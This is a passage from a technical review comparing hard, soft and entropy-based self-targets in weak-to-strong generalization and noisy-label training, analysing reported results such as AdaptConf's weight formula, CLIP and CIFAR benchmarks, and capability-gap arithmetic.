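The CIFAR-100 experiments differ from the usual weak-to-strong setup in two ways. First, the student starts from scratch, so it has no latent knowledge that a self-target could preserve, and any benefit must come from what it learns during the run. Second, distillation benchmarks normally have the supervisor label the same images it was trained on, so its labels are more accurate than its test score suggests and contain fewer errors to correct. The ViT-B experiments are closer to the usual setup in what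 the student knows at the start, and there AugConf on weak labels gained only 0.06 and 0.16 points.

### AdaptConf's weight

AdaptConf replaces α with a weight β, which depends on how well the student's prediction fits two hard labels. Write p_a for the student's probability for its own top class and p_b for its probability for the supervisor's top class. The printed formula is

β = exp(CE_a) / (exp(CE_a) + exp(CE_b))

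where CE_a and CE_b are the student's cross-entropies against those two classes. Cross-entropy against a hard label is −log of the probability, so its exponential is 1 divided by the probability. The formula therefore reduces to

β = p_b / (p_a + p_b)

When the student and supervisor choose the same class, β is one half, however confident the student is. When they differ, β is below one half and shrinks as the student becomes more confident. If the student assigns a probability of 0.8 to its own answer and 0.1 to the supervisor's, β is 0.11, so the weak label makes up 89% of the target.

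Guo and colleagues intended the opposite, that a confident student would rely more on its own prediction. Putting a minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would do that, since β would become p_a / (p_a + p_b), or 0.89 in the same example. Their account of training is compatible with either sign. They report that β equals one half for a growing share of images as the student comes to agree with the supervisor, and both formulas give one half when the models agree.

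The sign makes a large difference to a disagreement. Take the running two-class example, with w = 0.3 and p = 0.8, and treat β as a constant in the gradient. Under the printed formula β starts at 0.2, and the gradient is 0.36, compared with 0.15 at a fixed α of 0.5 and 0.50 in plain training. As p falls, β rises towards one half, and the student settles at

p = 1 / (2 − w)

This is 0.59 here, so the student keeps its answer, but with less confidence than the 0.65 it would have at a fixed α of 0.5. (If the gradient also flows through β, its confidence settles at 0.56.) With the sign reversed, the gradient is −w(1 − p), which is negative for any w above zero. The student would then grow more certain of its answer without limit, regardless of the supervisor's soft label.

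AdaptConf's printed formula is a more cautious version of the confidence loss, and the intended formula is much bolder. AdaptConf's 22 wins over AugConf could support either the cautious or the bolder version, depending on which formula produced them. Anyone who reuses the method would need to check the sign in the code first.

### The sweeps of α and temperature

Guo and colleagues also varied α in AugConf from 0.1 to 0.9 and a temperature in AdaptConf from 0.1 to 8. AdaptConf's accuracy changed less across its range and was higher on average, so they conclude that AdaptConf is more robust.

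The temperature sweep looks like the missing test of softer self-targets, but it isn't one. AdaptConf's self-target is the student's top class, and dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which class is on top. The self-target is therefore equally hard at every temperature. What the temperature does change is the softness of the weak labels and the weight β. If T divides the student's logits in the printed formula, then

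β = p_b^(1/T) / (p_a^(1/T) + p_b^(1/T))

For the student that assigns 0.8 and 0.1, β is nearly zero at T = 0.1, 0.11 at T = 1 and 0.44 at T = 8. A low temperature turns off the self-target wherever the models disagree, and a high temperature makes AdaptConf similar to AugConf with α = 0.5.

The formula also explains part of the apparent robustness. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the self-target's weight by nine on every image. Changing T leaves β at one half on images where the models agree and never raises it above one half on the others. The two sweeps therefore cover very different ranges, and only the α sweep includes settings where the student's own answer outweighs the weak label.

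### When a fixed weight fails

The later paper *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used the same three losses and found much larger differences. The student was CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. As in the original weak-to-strong experiment, smaller image classifiers learned from true labels and then labeled images they had not seen. The DomainNet tasks have 345 classes of objects in six visual styles, including infographics (Infograph) and quick sketches from an online game (Quickdraw). OfficeHome is a smaller set in four styles.

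The student, CLIP, was fine-tuned in two ways. A linear probe trains a new final layer on fixed image features. Prompt tuning adjusts the text that CLIP combines with each class name, so the student starts with some information about what the classes look like. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the styles where marked.

| Task and fine-tuning | Supervisor | KD | Fixed α | Per-image weight |
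|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infograph, linear probe | 31.71 | 35.78 | 18.37 | 33.78 |
| Infograph, prompt tuning | 31.71 | 36.03 | 20.97 | 35.96 |
| Quickdraw, linear probe | 46.70 | 48.15 | 30.59 | 47.80 |
| Quickdraw, prompt tuning | 46.70 | 47.34 | 43.60 | 47.42 |
| DomainNet average, linear probe | 58.47 | 61.07 | 54.01 | 60.69 |
| DomainNet average, prompt tuning | 58.47 | 60.82 | 57.47 | 60.85 |
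| OfficeHome average, linear probe | 58.83 | 69.51 | 70.70 | 71.95 |
| OfficeHome average, prompt tuning | 58.83 | 71.45 | 72.92 | 73.70 |

(The OfficeHome averages here come from the four accuracies for each method. The paper prints averages about half a point lower for these methods.)

On OfficeHome, the three losses ranked as they did for Guo and colleagues, with gaps of one or two points. On Infograph and Quickdraw, a fixed α left the student well below its supervisor, with a PGR of −0.70 for a linear probe on Infograph. A fixed α also fell far below KD on Infograph when the student was BLIP, another image-text model, so the failure was not specific to CLIP.

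One possible cause is that the hard target can turn a wrong early guess into a firm answer before the weak labels have corrected it. With 345 classes, the student's top class may have a probability of only 0.1, yet the hard target still pushes it up with a force of 0.9 before multiplication by α. The printed per-image weight limits this, because β falls as the student grows confident in an answer that differs from the supervisor's, and the weak label regains influence.

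If this is right, a fixed α should do less harm when the student's first guesses are better. The Quickdraw results fit, since a fixed α scored 17.6 points below KD with the linear probe but only 3.7 below with prompt tuning. Tests with five other supervisors on the clip-art images also fit, since a fixed α did worse than KD for all five with a linear probe and better for all five with prompt tuning. The Infograph results fit poorly, because prompt tuning narrowed the gap only from 17.4 points to 15.1. When Li and colleagues switched to two other versions of CLIP on clip art, a fixed α beat KD even with a linear probe.

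On most tasks, the paper's own method did better than any target that included the student's predictions. It trains one vector per class, starting from CLIP's text representation of the class name, and uses only the weak labels as targets. It reached 46.14% on Infograph and averaged 64.74% on DomainNet. For these tasks, starting the student from CLIP's text representations helped more than adding its predictions to the target.

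### An entropy penalty for video quality

Some vision papers use "confidence loss" to mean a soft target. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a student of about eight billion parameters to judge which of two videos looks better. The labels came from five existing quality models and from artificial distortions of known severity. Their confidence loss is the entropy of the student's predictions, which is the entropy penalty described earlier.

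The weight on the penalty changes with the example. After a warm-up over the first 10% of training, it is

λ = exp(H/T) / (exp(H/T) + exp(CE/T))

Here H is the student's entropy, CE is its cross-entropy against the weak label, and T rescales the two losses rather than the predictions. Cao and colleagues say they want the student to reinforce its confident predictions, especially those that differ from the weak labels. The formula again does the opposite. T is 0.1 at the end of the warm-up. For a single two-way prediction, λ is then 0.90 if the student gives the weak label a probability of 0.9, and almost zero if it gives the weak label 0.1. Averaging the losses over all the words of an answer would shrink this difference but not reverse it.

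Adding the penalty made almost no difference on familiar kinds of video. The rank correlation with human scores went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the linear correlation from 0.863 to 0.865. But Cao and colleagues report clear gains on unfamiliar kinds, such as gaming footage and compressed 4K video. Given how the weight works, those gains probably come from greater confidence in answers the weak labels already support. They did not try a hard self-target, so the result does not show whether hard or soft self-targets work better for video.

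### Hard, soft and entropy targets without weak labels

More direct comparisons come from test-time adaptation, in which a trained classifier adjusts to altered images using only its own predictions. There are no weak labels, so these experiments show how well each target improves a model's predictions, but not how well it preserves an answer that conflicts with a supervisor's label.

Rusak and colleagues tested several targets on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. Their score is an error rate relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. A ResNet50 scored 69.5 without adaptation, 60.1 with soft self-targets and 53.8 with hard ones. Using hard targets only where the model's confidence was above 0.5 improved the score to 51.9. In a related test, a ResNet50 adapted with an entropy penalty scored 50.0.

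Soft targets did poorly, as the cancellation described earlier would lead us to expect. Rusak and colleagues generated the targets with a copy of the model that they updated after each pass through the data. At the start of a pass, the copy and the student are identical, so the soft target produces no gradient until the two differ. The drop in error from 69.5 to 60.1 may have little to do with the targets. In another of their tests, recomputing the network's normalization statistics on the new images, without self-targets, lowered the error from 76.7 to 62.2.

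The best score on ImageNet-C, 48.9, came from a hard target with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. This loss multiplies the usual push, 1 − p, by p^r, where p is the probability of the top class and r is between 0 and 1. At r = 1, predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 receive the same push, whereas ordinary cross-entropy pushes the first nine times as hard. Like an entropy penalty, this reduces the influence of uncertain guesses.

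The order reversed on smaller datasets. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error was 8.5% with the entropy penalty and 9.0% with the robust hard target. Rusak and colleagues found the same reversal on other small datasets and recommend testing both. The reason is unclear because the datasets differ in size, difficulty and number of classes.

Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, searched for the best adaptation loss by having an algorithm learn one from a broad class of functions. The learned loss was very close to the entropy of the predictions at a rescaled temperature. They then proposed "conjugate" labels, soft self-targets whose form depends on the loss the classifier was originally trained with. For cross-entropy, the conjugate label is the model's own probability and the resulting loss is its entropy, with the gradient flowing through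 the target. According to *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, conjugate labels outperformed other self-targets on many benchmarks.

*Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) compared hard and soft versions of a target within a larger method and found no significant difference, though the hard version did slightly better. The method trains a separate set of outputs, based on running averages for each class, to match the model's prediction. Because those outputs differ from the prediction, even a soft target with stop-gradient provides a training signal.

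## How does noise in the weak labels affect the choice?

The pattern of errors in the weak labels matters at least as much as the number of errors. If the errors are random, a student with enough labels averages them out, which leaves little for a self-target to correct. More labels don't fix errors that follow a rule the student can learn, because the student only learns the rule better. A self-target can then help, provided the student forms its own answer before it learns the rule, and a hard target preserves that answer better than an entropy penalty does.

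### Random errors and errors the student can learn

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, estimate what a randomly flipped label is worth. With two balanced classes and a flip rate f, one noisy label carries this share of the information in a clean one:

1 − H(f) / log 2

A label that is flipped with probability f carries a share 1 − H(f) of the information in a clean label, where H is the entropy defined earlier. The share is 0.28 at f = 0.2 and 0.03 at f = 0.4, so 10,000 labels with a 40% flip rate carry about as much information as 290 clean ones. That may still be enough for a pretrained model to identify the task. The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the labeler makes the same mistake on every similar example, extra labels stop helping, and the student's error levels off near the labeler's.

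One study compared real labeling mistakes with random label flips on medical images, using labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on images and text. At equal error rates, students trained with the real mistakes had AUCs 0.09 to 0.11 lower than those trained with random flips on tissue slides, and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on skin lesions. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, their AUCs were 0.03 to 0.04 higher, because BiomedCLIP's coarse split into normal and abnormal still carried some information about each disease. The students were smaller than BiomedCLIP and did not train on their own predictions, so the comparison concerns only the labels.

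Burns and colleagues tested a student that could reproduce any rule its supervisor had learned. They trained linear probes on a mid-sized model's internal features for SciQ questions, giving the supervisor only the first k features and the student all of them. The supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and gave hard labels to another 13,000. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and its predictions matched the supervisor's far more often than they matched the true answers. When the researchers instead randomly flipped true labels to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

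A third version randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features, and the student reached roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. For example, if a supervisor is right 80% of the time and 20% of its labels are flipped at random, the labels are right 68% of the time (some flips correct mistakes), but the student would still reach about 80%. These probes used no self-target, so plain training alone removed the random errors, though it kept the systematic ones.

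### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels for each language dataset, all exactly as accurate as a real weak supervisor. One set had random errors. In the others, the errors were on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between the sets, and the value of the methods for improving it also depended on the type of error.

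With random errors, students also often kept improving throughout training, without the late decline seen under a real supervisor, so a self-target had less decline to prevent. Burns and colleagues warn against concluding much from such easy cases, because random noise is very different from the errors that human supervisors make.

The two sets built from the ceiling model's confidence would make a good test of hard against soft targets. Where the strong model is unsure, a hard target turns a nearly even prediction into a definite answer and then reinforces it, while an entropy penalty has almost no effect, so the weak label determines what the student learns. Where the strong model is confident and right, either target could preserve the answer if α is large enough. But the student must first reach that answer, and with a 30% error rate the labels would be wrong on all of the 30% of questions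 that the ceiling model is most confident about.

In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak label and asked the model what it thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, but the ±0.108 on its average is more than twice the average.

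The rule "repeat the label in the prompt" is so easy that a student can learn it while α is still small. After that, the student predicts the supervisor's answer, and any self-target, hard or soft, reinforces that answer. A copy of the student frozen before fine-tuning cannot have learned this rule, although the label in the prompt might still influence its predictions. So self-targets help most when the student can learn the supervisor's errors but learns them more slowly than it learns the task.

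### How the targets respond as errors accumulate

A simple calculation shows why hard targets and entropy penalties suit different errors. In this example, the student cannot tell a group of questions apart, so they share one logit. The supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each question. Inverting a share f of these labels to 0.1 changes the average label to 0.9 − 0.8f. The table gives the student's final probability for the right answer at α = 0.5, with a threshold of 0.5 for the hard target.

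| Share inverted | Plain training | Hard target, student starts above 0.5 | Hard target, student starts below 0.5 | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

As long as most labels in the group are right, plain training gives the right answer, though with less confidence as noise increases. The entropy penalty restores much of that confidence whichever answer the student initially favors. The hard target does the same if the student initially favors the right answer, but locks in the mistake if it favors the wrong one. A warm-up largely removes this danger when the errors are random.

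In the last row most of the group's labels are wrong. Random errors at realistic rates seldom do this to a large group, but a supervisor that misunderstands one type of question does it routinely. The entropy penalty then follows the majority and makes the student surer of the error. Only the hard target can keep the right answer, and only if the student already had it. (A soft target with stop-gradient ends where plain training does in every row.)

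*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured this loss of confidence in a classifier trained on labels from a language model. With clean labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% random noise, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below accuracy. Swapping 20% of labels between easily confused options left it only 7.2 points below. Each result with noisy labels comes from one run, and part of the shift may come from the calibration step, which set its temperatures on equally noisy labels. But the direction of the shift fits the calculation, and a self-target could correct this underconfidence without changing any answers.

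### Artificial noise on images, 2014 to 2021

Reed and colleagues proposed the blended target in 2014 in research on artificial noise. Joint Optimization (Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) goes further by alternating between updating the network and rewriting the labels. Loss Correction (Arazo and colleagues, 2019) estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and adjusts the loss accordingly.

Xu, Quek and Chong (2021) reran both methods on CIFAR-10 in *Training Classifiers that are Universally Robust to All Label Noise Levels*. They changed some labels to a similar class, such as truck to automobile. The noise level is the share of labels they changed in the five affected classes, and the figures are each method's best test accuracy in percent.

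| Method | 30% noise | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.30 | 84.28 | 77.40 | 67.54 | 52.70 |
| Loss Correction | 90.87 | 87.21 | 74.63 | 58.82 | 53.04 |
| Joint Optimization | 92.01 | 89.56 | 84.56 | 78.21 | 76.00 |

Loss Correction beat plain training by almost three points at 40% noise but trailed it by almost three at 50%, where correct labels stop being the majority in the affected classes, and by nearly nine at 60%. One would expect this from a method that relies on predictions learned from the same noisy labels. The failure is not inevitable, however, since Joint Optimization gained more as the noise rose.

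The same study directly compares hard and soft blends. The predictions came from an ensemble of teachers trained on a cleaner subset of the data, and they changed a label only where the ensemble's confidence was at least 0.7. Hard and soft blends performed about equally well, both with random noise and with swaps between similar classes. Replacing the label outright with the ensemble's top class did worse when noise was low, because it discarded given labels that were usually right.

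The tie between hard and soft targets is weak evidence that they work equally well, because the confidence rule made them nearly the same. Rounding a prediction of at least 0.7 moves it by at most 0.3, and averaging it equally with the original label halves that to 0.15. The least confident predictions, which rounding would change most, kept their original labels. The predictions also came from separate models with access to clean data, whereas self-targets come only from the student.

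Another experiment in the study is more informative about soft self-targets because it added an entropy penalty to the student itself. With random noise at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the penalty raised accuracy by 1.8, 2.2, 2.3 and 1.3 points. With swaps between similar classes, the changes were 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.0 points. Random noise spreads the wrong labels over many classes, so the right class usually stands out and the penalty can increase its lead. Swaps leave the student's predictions split between two classes. As the earlier three-class example showed, an entropy penalty then lowers the probabilities of the remaining classes but barely affects the choice between the top two. The study did not test a hard self-target in this experiment.

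Noise can also erase the advantage of soft labels over hard ones when the labels come from outside the student. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, simulated two clouds of points and estimated their centers from labeled samples. Exact probabilities gave better estimates than hard labels at every sample size, with the largest gain in small samples. When the researchers added noise to the probabilities but not to the hard labels, the probabilities kept their advantage only in small samples. Takanami and colleagues similarly found that in self-distillation, soft targets mattered most when data were scarce or labels were fairly clean.

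Even the label swaps on CIFAR-10 are random within each class. Every truck has the same chance of being labeled an automobile, so nothing in the picture shows which labels are wrong. A weak model fails on particular inputs, often for reasons visible in the input, and Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A method that works with 40% noise on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail with a supervisor that is wrong on 25% of questions, if the questions it gets wrong have something in common.

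### Noisy labels with a weak supervisor

Guo and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger version of the same kind of network on CIFAR labels with artificial noise, and used the smaller one to supervise the larger. In the table, "swapped" means the noise changed labels to a similar class. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and noise | Supervisor | Student without supervisor | KD | Fixed α (AugConf) | Per-image weight (AdaptConf) |
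|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, swapped | 92.98 | 93.69 | 93.54 | 92.60 | 93.69 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 95.80 | 96.13 | 95.90 | 95.10 | 96.13 |
| CIFAR-100, swapped | 73.20 | 74.80 | 75.49 | 74.99 | 75.61 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 76.16 | 78.20 | 77.61 | 78.34 | 78.64 |

The hard target with a fixed α did worse than plain distillation in three of the four settings, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and better in the fourth, by 0.7. On CIFAR-10 it also did worse than the supervisor. In the tests without added noise, it had usually beaten distillation. The per-image weight beat distillation in all four settings, but on CIFAR-10 it only matched a student trained without a supervisor.

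The type of noise does not explain the pattern. Within each dataset, the fixed α compared better with distillation under random noise, where a self-target should have less to fix. The losses may be due more to how little there was to gain. On CIFAR-10, the student was less than one point better than its supervisor without any help, so its disagreements with the supervisor were not much more likely to be right than wrong, and a target that reinforces them all can easily do harm. The fixed α won only where the student's lead was largest, at two points. Four settings are too few to settle this, and none included a soft self-target.

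### Inverted labels on language tasks

In their study of f-divergences, Yao and colleagues added noise to weak labels on language tasks by replacing the probability w with 1 − w on 10% to 50% of the examples. They used GPT-2 models of different sizes as supervisors and students, on the harmlessness and helpfulness data described earlier. Cross-entropy lost accuracy significantly between 10% and 40% noise. The squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and cannot exceed a fixed limit, stayed the most accurate, sometimes beating the next-best loss by as much as three points.

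Random flips should average out given enough data, so the decline probably reflects too little data. Each student trained on only 4,000 weak labels and saw each one once. By Xu, James and Ryu's estimate, 4,000 labels with 40% random flips are worth fewer than 120 clean ones, before counting the supervisor's own mistakes.

The results at 50% noise are harder to interpret. Half the labels are inverted, so they contain no information about the task, and a student should score about 50%. On harmlessness, however, every loss scored between 26% and 45%. Perhaps the inversions by chance left the labels slightly biased towards the wrong answer, and the students learned that bias. In that case, a loss that scored 44% was worse at learning from its labels than one that scored 30%, and its higher score is not good evidence that it is more robust.

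Yao and colleagues also tested the hard self-target, but only without added noise. The Hellinger distance had no clear lead in that test, which they suggest is because the confidence term had already dealt with the noise. A simpler explanation is that the Hellinger distance had no clear lead on the original labels even without the confidence term. Testing the hard target and an entropy penalty on the inverted labels would take little compute, and the calculation above predicts similar results for the two after a proper warm-up.

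In the earlier paper on reverse KL, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite noise as a motivation but do not test the method with added noise. They argue that reverse KL makes the student follow the supervisor's confident predictions and give less weight to its unreliable low probabilities. On ordinary weak labels, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 comparisons with GPT-2 models. Adding a hard self-target with α = 0.2 improved the results slightly more. They kept α low because their batches were small and they feared the confidence term would be unstable.

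They also warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise. On a group of questions that share one logit, cross-entropy settles at the average of the weak probabilities, and reverse KL settles at the average of their logits. If three labels give the right answer 0.8 and a fourth gives it 0.01, cross-entropy ends at 0.60 and reverse KL at 0.47. Under reverse KL, one very confident mistake is therefore enough to pull the prediction below 0.5, despite three moderately confident correct labels. The product target has the same weakness because multiplying probabilities adds their logits.

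### Dropping uncertain labels

Another response to noise is to train only on labels the supervisor is confident in. Dropping an example has the same effect as giving it a soft self-target with stop-gradient at α = 1, because neither produces a gradient. Filtering therefore amounts to setting α to 0 for examples where the supervisor is confident and to 1 for the rest.

Burns and colleagues found that such filtering helped only when the supervisor was very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped being useful at roughly 70% to 80%. If the labels are calibrated, the information they carry may explain this. By the information formula, a label of 0.55 carries less than 1% of the information in a clean label, and one of 0.9 carries 53%. A supervisor with 60% accuracy produces mostly labels like the 0.55 one, and each of them pulls a confident student back towards 0.5. A better supervisor produces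 fewer of these, so the filter starts to discard useful labels.

Other studies are more favorable. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports that filtering by uncertainty improved the student's results. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that stricter filters left more accurate labels. After training on those labels, the strong model answered the discarded questions, and the answers that passed a second uncertainty filter became new training data. In the terms used here, the recovered questions get a self-target from a frozen copy with α = 1, and the questions that passed the first filter keep the weak label alone.

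Delaying the uncertain labels may work better than dropping them. In the Anthropic experiment, Wen and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, including training on confident labels, and the best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents found a method that reached 0.68 by training the student for two passes on the more confident half of the labels, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the agents could score unlimited attempts on the test set, which inflates their results. But the order makes sense for self-targets as well, since the student would form its answers from the best labels before α rises.

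A filter based on the supervisor's confidence cannot catch mistakes that the supervisor makes confidently. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal representations whether each weak label is correct. Training on the labels that passed this filter often matched training on true labels, and sometimes did better. Cleaner labels explain only part of the gain, because the filter also favored easier examples. A comparison of hard and soft self-targets on filtered labels would therefore have to separate the effect of less noise from the effect of easier data.

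## How do task difficulty and the capability gap affect the choice?

A hard self-target preserves the student's disagreements with the supervisor, so it helps when the student is right in most of them. This is likely if the student is already much more accurate than the supervisor when α rises. If the two are about equally accurate, a target that preserves only the student's confident disagreements can do better, as long as confidence is a good sign of being right, which it often isn't on hard tasks.

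### A break-even rule

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the student and supervisor disagree on a fraction d of the examples. In every disagreement, exactly one of them is right. If the student is right in a fraction r of the disagreements, then

student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = dr − d(1 − r) = d(2r − 1)

If a student is 80% accurate, its supervisor is 70% accurate, and they disagree on 26% of examples, then 2r − 1 = 0.10/0.26, where r is the share of disagreements in which the student is right. This gives an r of about 0.69. Out of 100 examples, the student is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements and wrong in 8. A target that preserves the student's answers in all 26 avoids 18 of the supervisor's errors and keeps 8 of the student's. If the two models are equally accurate, r is one half no matter how often they disagree, and the target keeps as many errors as it avoids.

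The same ten-point lead can give other values of r. If the supervisor also makes every mistake the student makes, d is 0.10 and r is 1. If they never make the same mistake, d is 0.50 and r is 0.60.

With more than two classes, both models can be wrong and still disagree. If the student is right in a fraction a of the disagreements and the supervisor in a fraction b, the student's accuracy lead is d(a − b), where d is the share of examples on which they disagree. The two are equally accurate when a = b, and that shared value can be well below one half. A student that is right in 30% of the disagreements is still more accurate than a supervisor that is right in 20%. In the other 50%, both are wrong, so keeping the student's answer is no less accurate than adopting the supervisor's, but a hard target reinforces a wrong answer.

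The relevant accuracy is the student's on the training examples when α rises, which may be far below its ceiling. The rule also compares keeping every disagreement with giving up every one, but plain training keeps some of them. Whether a self-target helps therefore depends on r for the disagreements that plain training would have erased.

### All disagreements or only the confident ones

An entropy penalty with a large α preserves only the answers the student holds with some confidence, whereas a hard target with a large enough α preserves all the student's answers. Which is better depends on the capability gap. In the example with a ten-point lead, suppose the student is confident in 10 of the 26 disagreements and right in 9 of those. Keeping all 26 answers puts the student 10 examples ahead of the supervisor. Keeping only the confident ones puts it 8 ahead, because it discards 16 answers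 of which 9 are right.

Now suppose both models score 70% and disagree on 26 examples, with the student right on 13. If the student is right on 8 of its 10 confident disagreements, it is right on only 5 of the other 16. Using its answers on all 26 gains nothing, while using only the 10 confident ones gives a net gain of 6 correct labels. A wide capability gap therefore favors the hard target, and a narrow one favors a more selective target. The selective target loses this advantage if the student's confidence doesn't predict whether it is right, because the student would then be right on about 5 of the 10 confident disagreements, for no net gain.

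### The confidence loss at different gaps

Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when they paired the smallest supervisor with the largest student. On many datasets, that student recovered almost the whole performance gap. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI found only a weak benefit in a test with a much smaller capability gap. Burns and colleagues also used a higher maximum α for their largest students, so their results do not separate the effect of a larger capability gap from that of putting more weight on the student's own predictions.

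The late decline in accuracy under plain training was mainly a problem when the capability gap was large. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising, so a self-target had little decline to prevent. Across all pairs of models, choosing the checkpoint with true labels instead of weak ones typically added about 10 points of PGR. At large gaps it added 15 points, and the confidence loss reduced that gain to about 5.

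Even with plain training, larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, although they had more capacity to copy them. This raises r at large gaps because, on a task with two answers, each mistake the student doesn't copy is a disagreement in which the student is right.

The confidence loss also did poorly on some datasets with inverse scaling, where larger models score lower even after training on true labels. On such a dataset, a student with far more compute than its supervisor can still be wrong on most of the examples where the two disagree.

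PGR can be lower across a wider capability gap even when the student improves more. In an image experiment with plain training, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two newer pretrained models. The first reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The second gained almost twice as many points over the supervisor, but its PGR was 42%, compared with 58% for the first.

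### The student's lead matters more than its ceiling

Lang and colleagues come closest to testing the capability gap and the task together, pairing the same student with two supervisors on three tasks. The table shows differences between the accuracies they report, in percentage points, sorted by the student's lead over its supervisor after plain training.

| Supervisor and task | Ceiling minus supervisor | Plain student minus supervisor | Change from adding the hard target |
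|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 28.70 | 13.20 | +4.30 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 22.55 | 4.82 | +1.38 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 9.60 | 4.30 | +1.40 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 10.59 | 2.24 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 10.99 | 1.93 | +1.68 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 25.00 | 0.98 | −3.67 |

The distance to the ceiling is a poor guide to whether a hard target will help. With GPT-2 as supervisor, BoolQ left 25 points of room for improvement, yet the hard target did the most harm there. The plainly trained student was less than one point ahead of GPT-2, so when the two disagreed, the student was hardly more likely to be right than wrong. If they disagreed on 26% of the questions, r, the share of disagreements in which the student is right, would be 0.52 on BoolQ and 0.75 on SciQ, where the hard target helped most. Six results are too few to establish that hard targets work better when the student is further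 ahead of its supervisor, and BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor does not fit that pattern.

Size had no consistent effect in Xu and colleagues' preference tasks. Compared with plain training, the confidence loss did best at the widest gap for GPT-2 models on harmlessness and Qwen models on helpfulness, but worst at the widest gap for GPT-2 models on helpfulness and Qwen models on harmlessness.

These results also show that low accuracy alone doesn't make self-targets harmful, since the confidence loss helped more often on helpfulness, the harder task. It had less room to help on harmlessness, where models were typically right 95% of the time, because two models that accurate can disagree on at most 10% of the examples.

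No published study appears to vary the softness of the self-target, the capability gap and task difficulty together. The comparisons by Burns, Lang, Xu and their colleagues mainly use the hard target, so the case for a more selective target at small gaps rests on the arithmetic above.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Lang and colleagues measured how well a strong model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. They trained a classifier on top of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using either questions from the same task or only ARC, a set of school science questions. The table gives the classifier's AUC in percent, where 50 is chance.

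| Task | Trained on the same task | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.1 | 89.3 |
| CosmosQA | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| BoolQ | 85.1 | 79.0 |
| Winogrande | 73.4 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K | 69.3 | 47.7 |

Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, and GSM8K consists of math word problems. Both are much harder for the Qwen model than SciQ or CosmosQA, and it was worse at judging its own answers on both. The right-hand column matters most for tasks that people cannot check, because the classifier would have to learn from easier tasks. The classifier did no better than chance on GSM8K. Part of the drop may come from the format, since ARC is multiple-choice and GSM8K requires a worked solution.

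A self-target uses the student's raw probability rather than a trained classifier, but the raw probability is probably not a much better guide on these tasks. This weakens the case for an entropy penalty on hard tasks. The value of a hard target depends mainly on whether the student is right more often than the supervisor.

The supervisor's confidence can be misleading too. *Trust Functions* compared ways of selecting weak labels for chess puzzles, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervising a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on randomly selected labels gave 38.1% accuracy, while training on the labels for which the supervisor reported the highest confidence gave 33.4%. The paper's filter, the small network described earlier, raised accuracy to 44.1%. Such a network might also help choose which of the student's own answers to keep, but like Lang and colleagues' classifier, it needs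 true labels.

### Chess, reward modeling and frozen copies

Burns and colleagues report results for the confidence loss only on their language datasets. They also studied chess puzzles and reward modeling, where a model predicts which chatbot reply people prefer, but the methods that worked best there did not use self-targets. Xu and colleagues later tested the confidence loss on reward modeling with open data. Nobody appears to have published a test on chess moves or generated solutions.

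The results of plain training varied widely across these tasks. On the language datasets, PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, PGR fell as the student grew, from above 40% at some small gaps to nearly zero with the weakest supervisors. In reward modeling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even at fairly small gaps.

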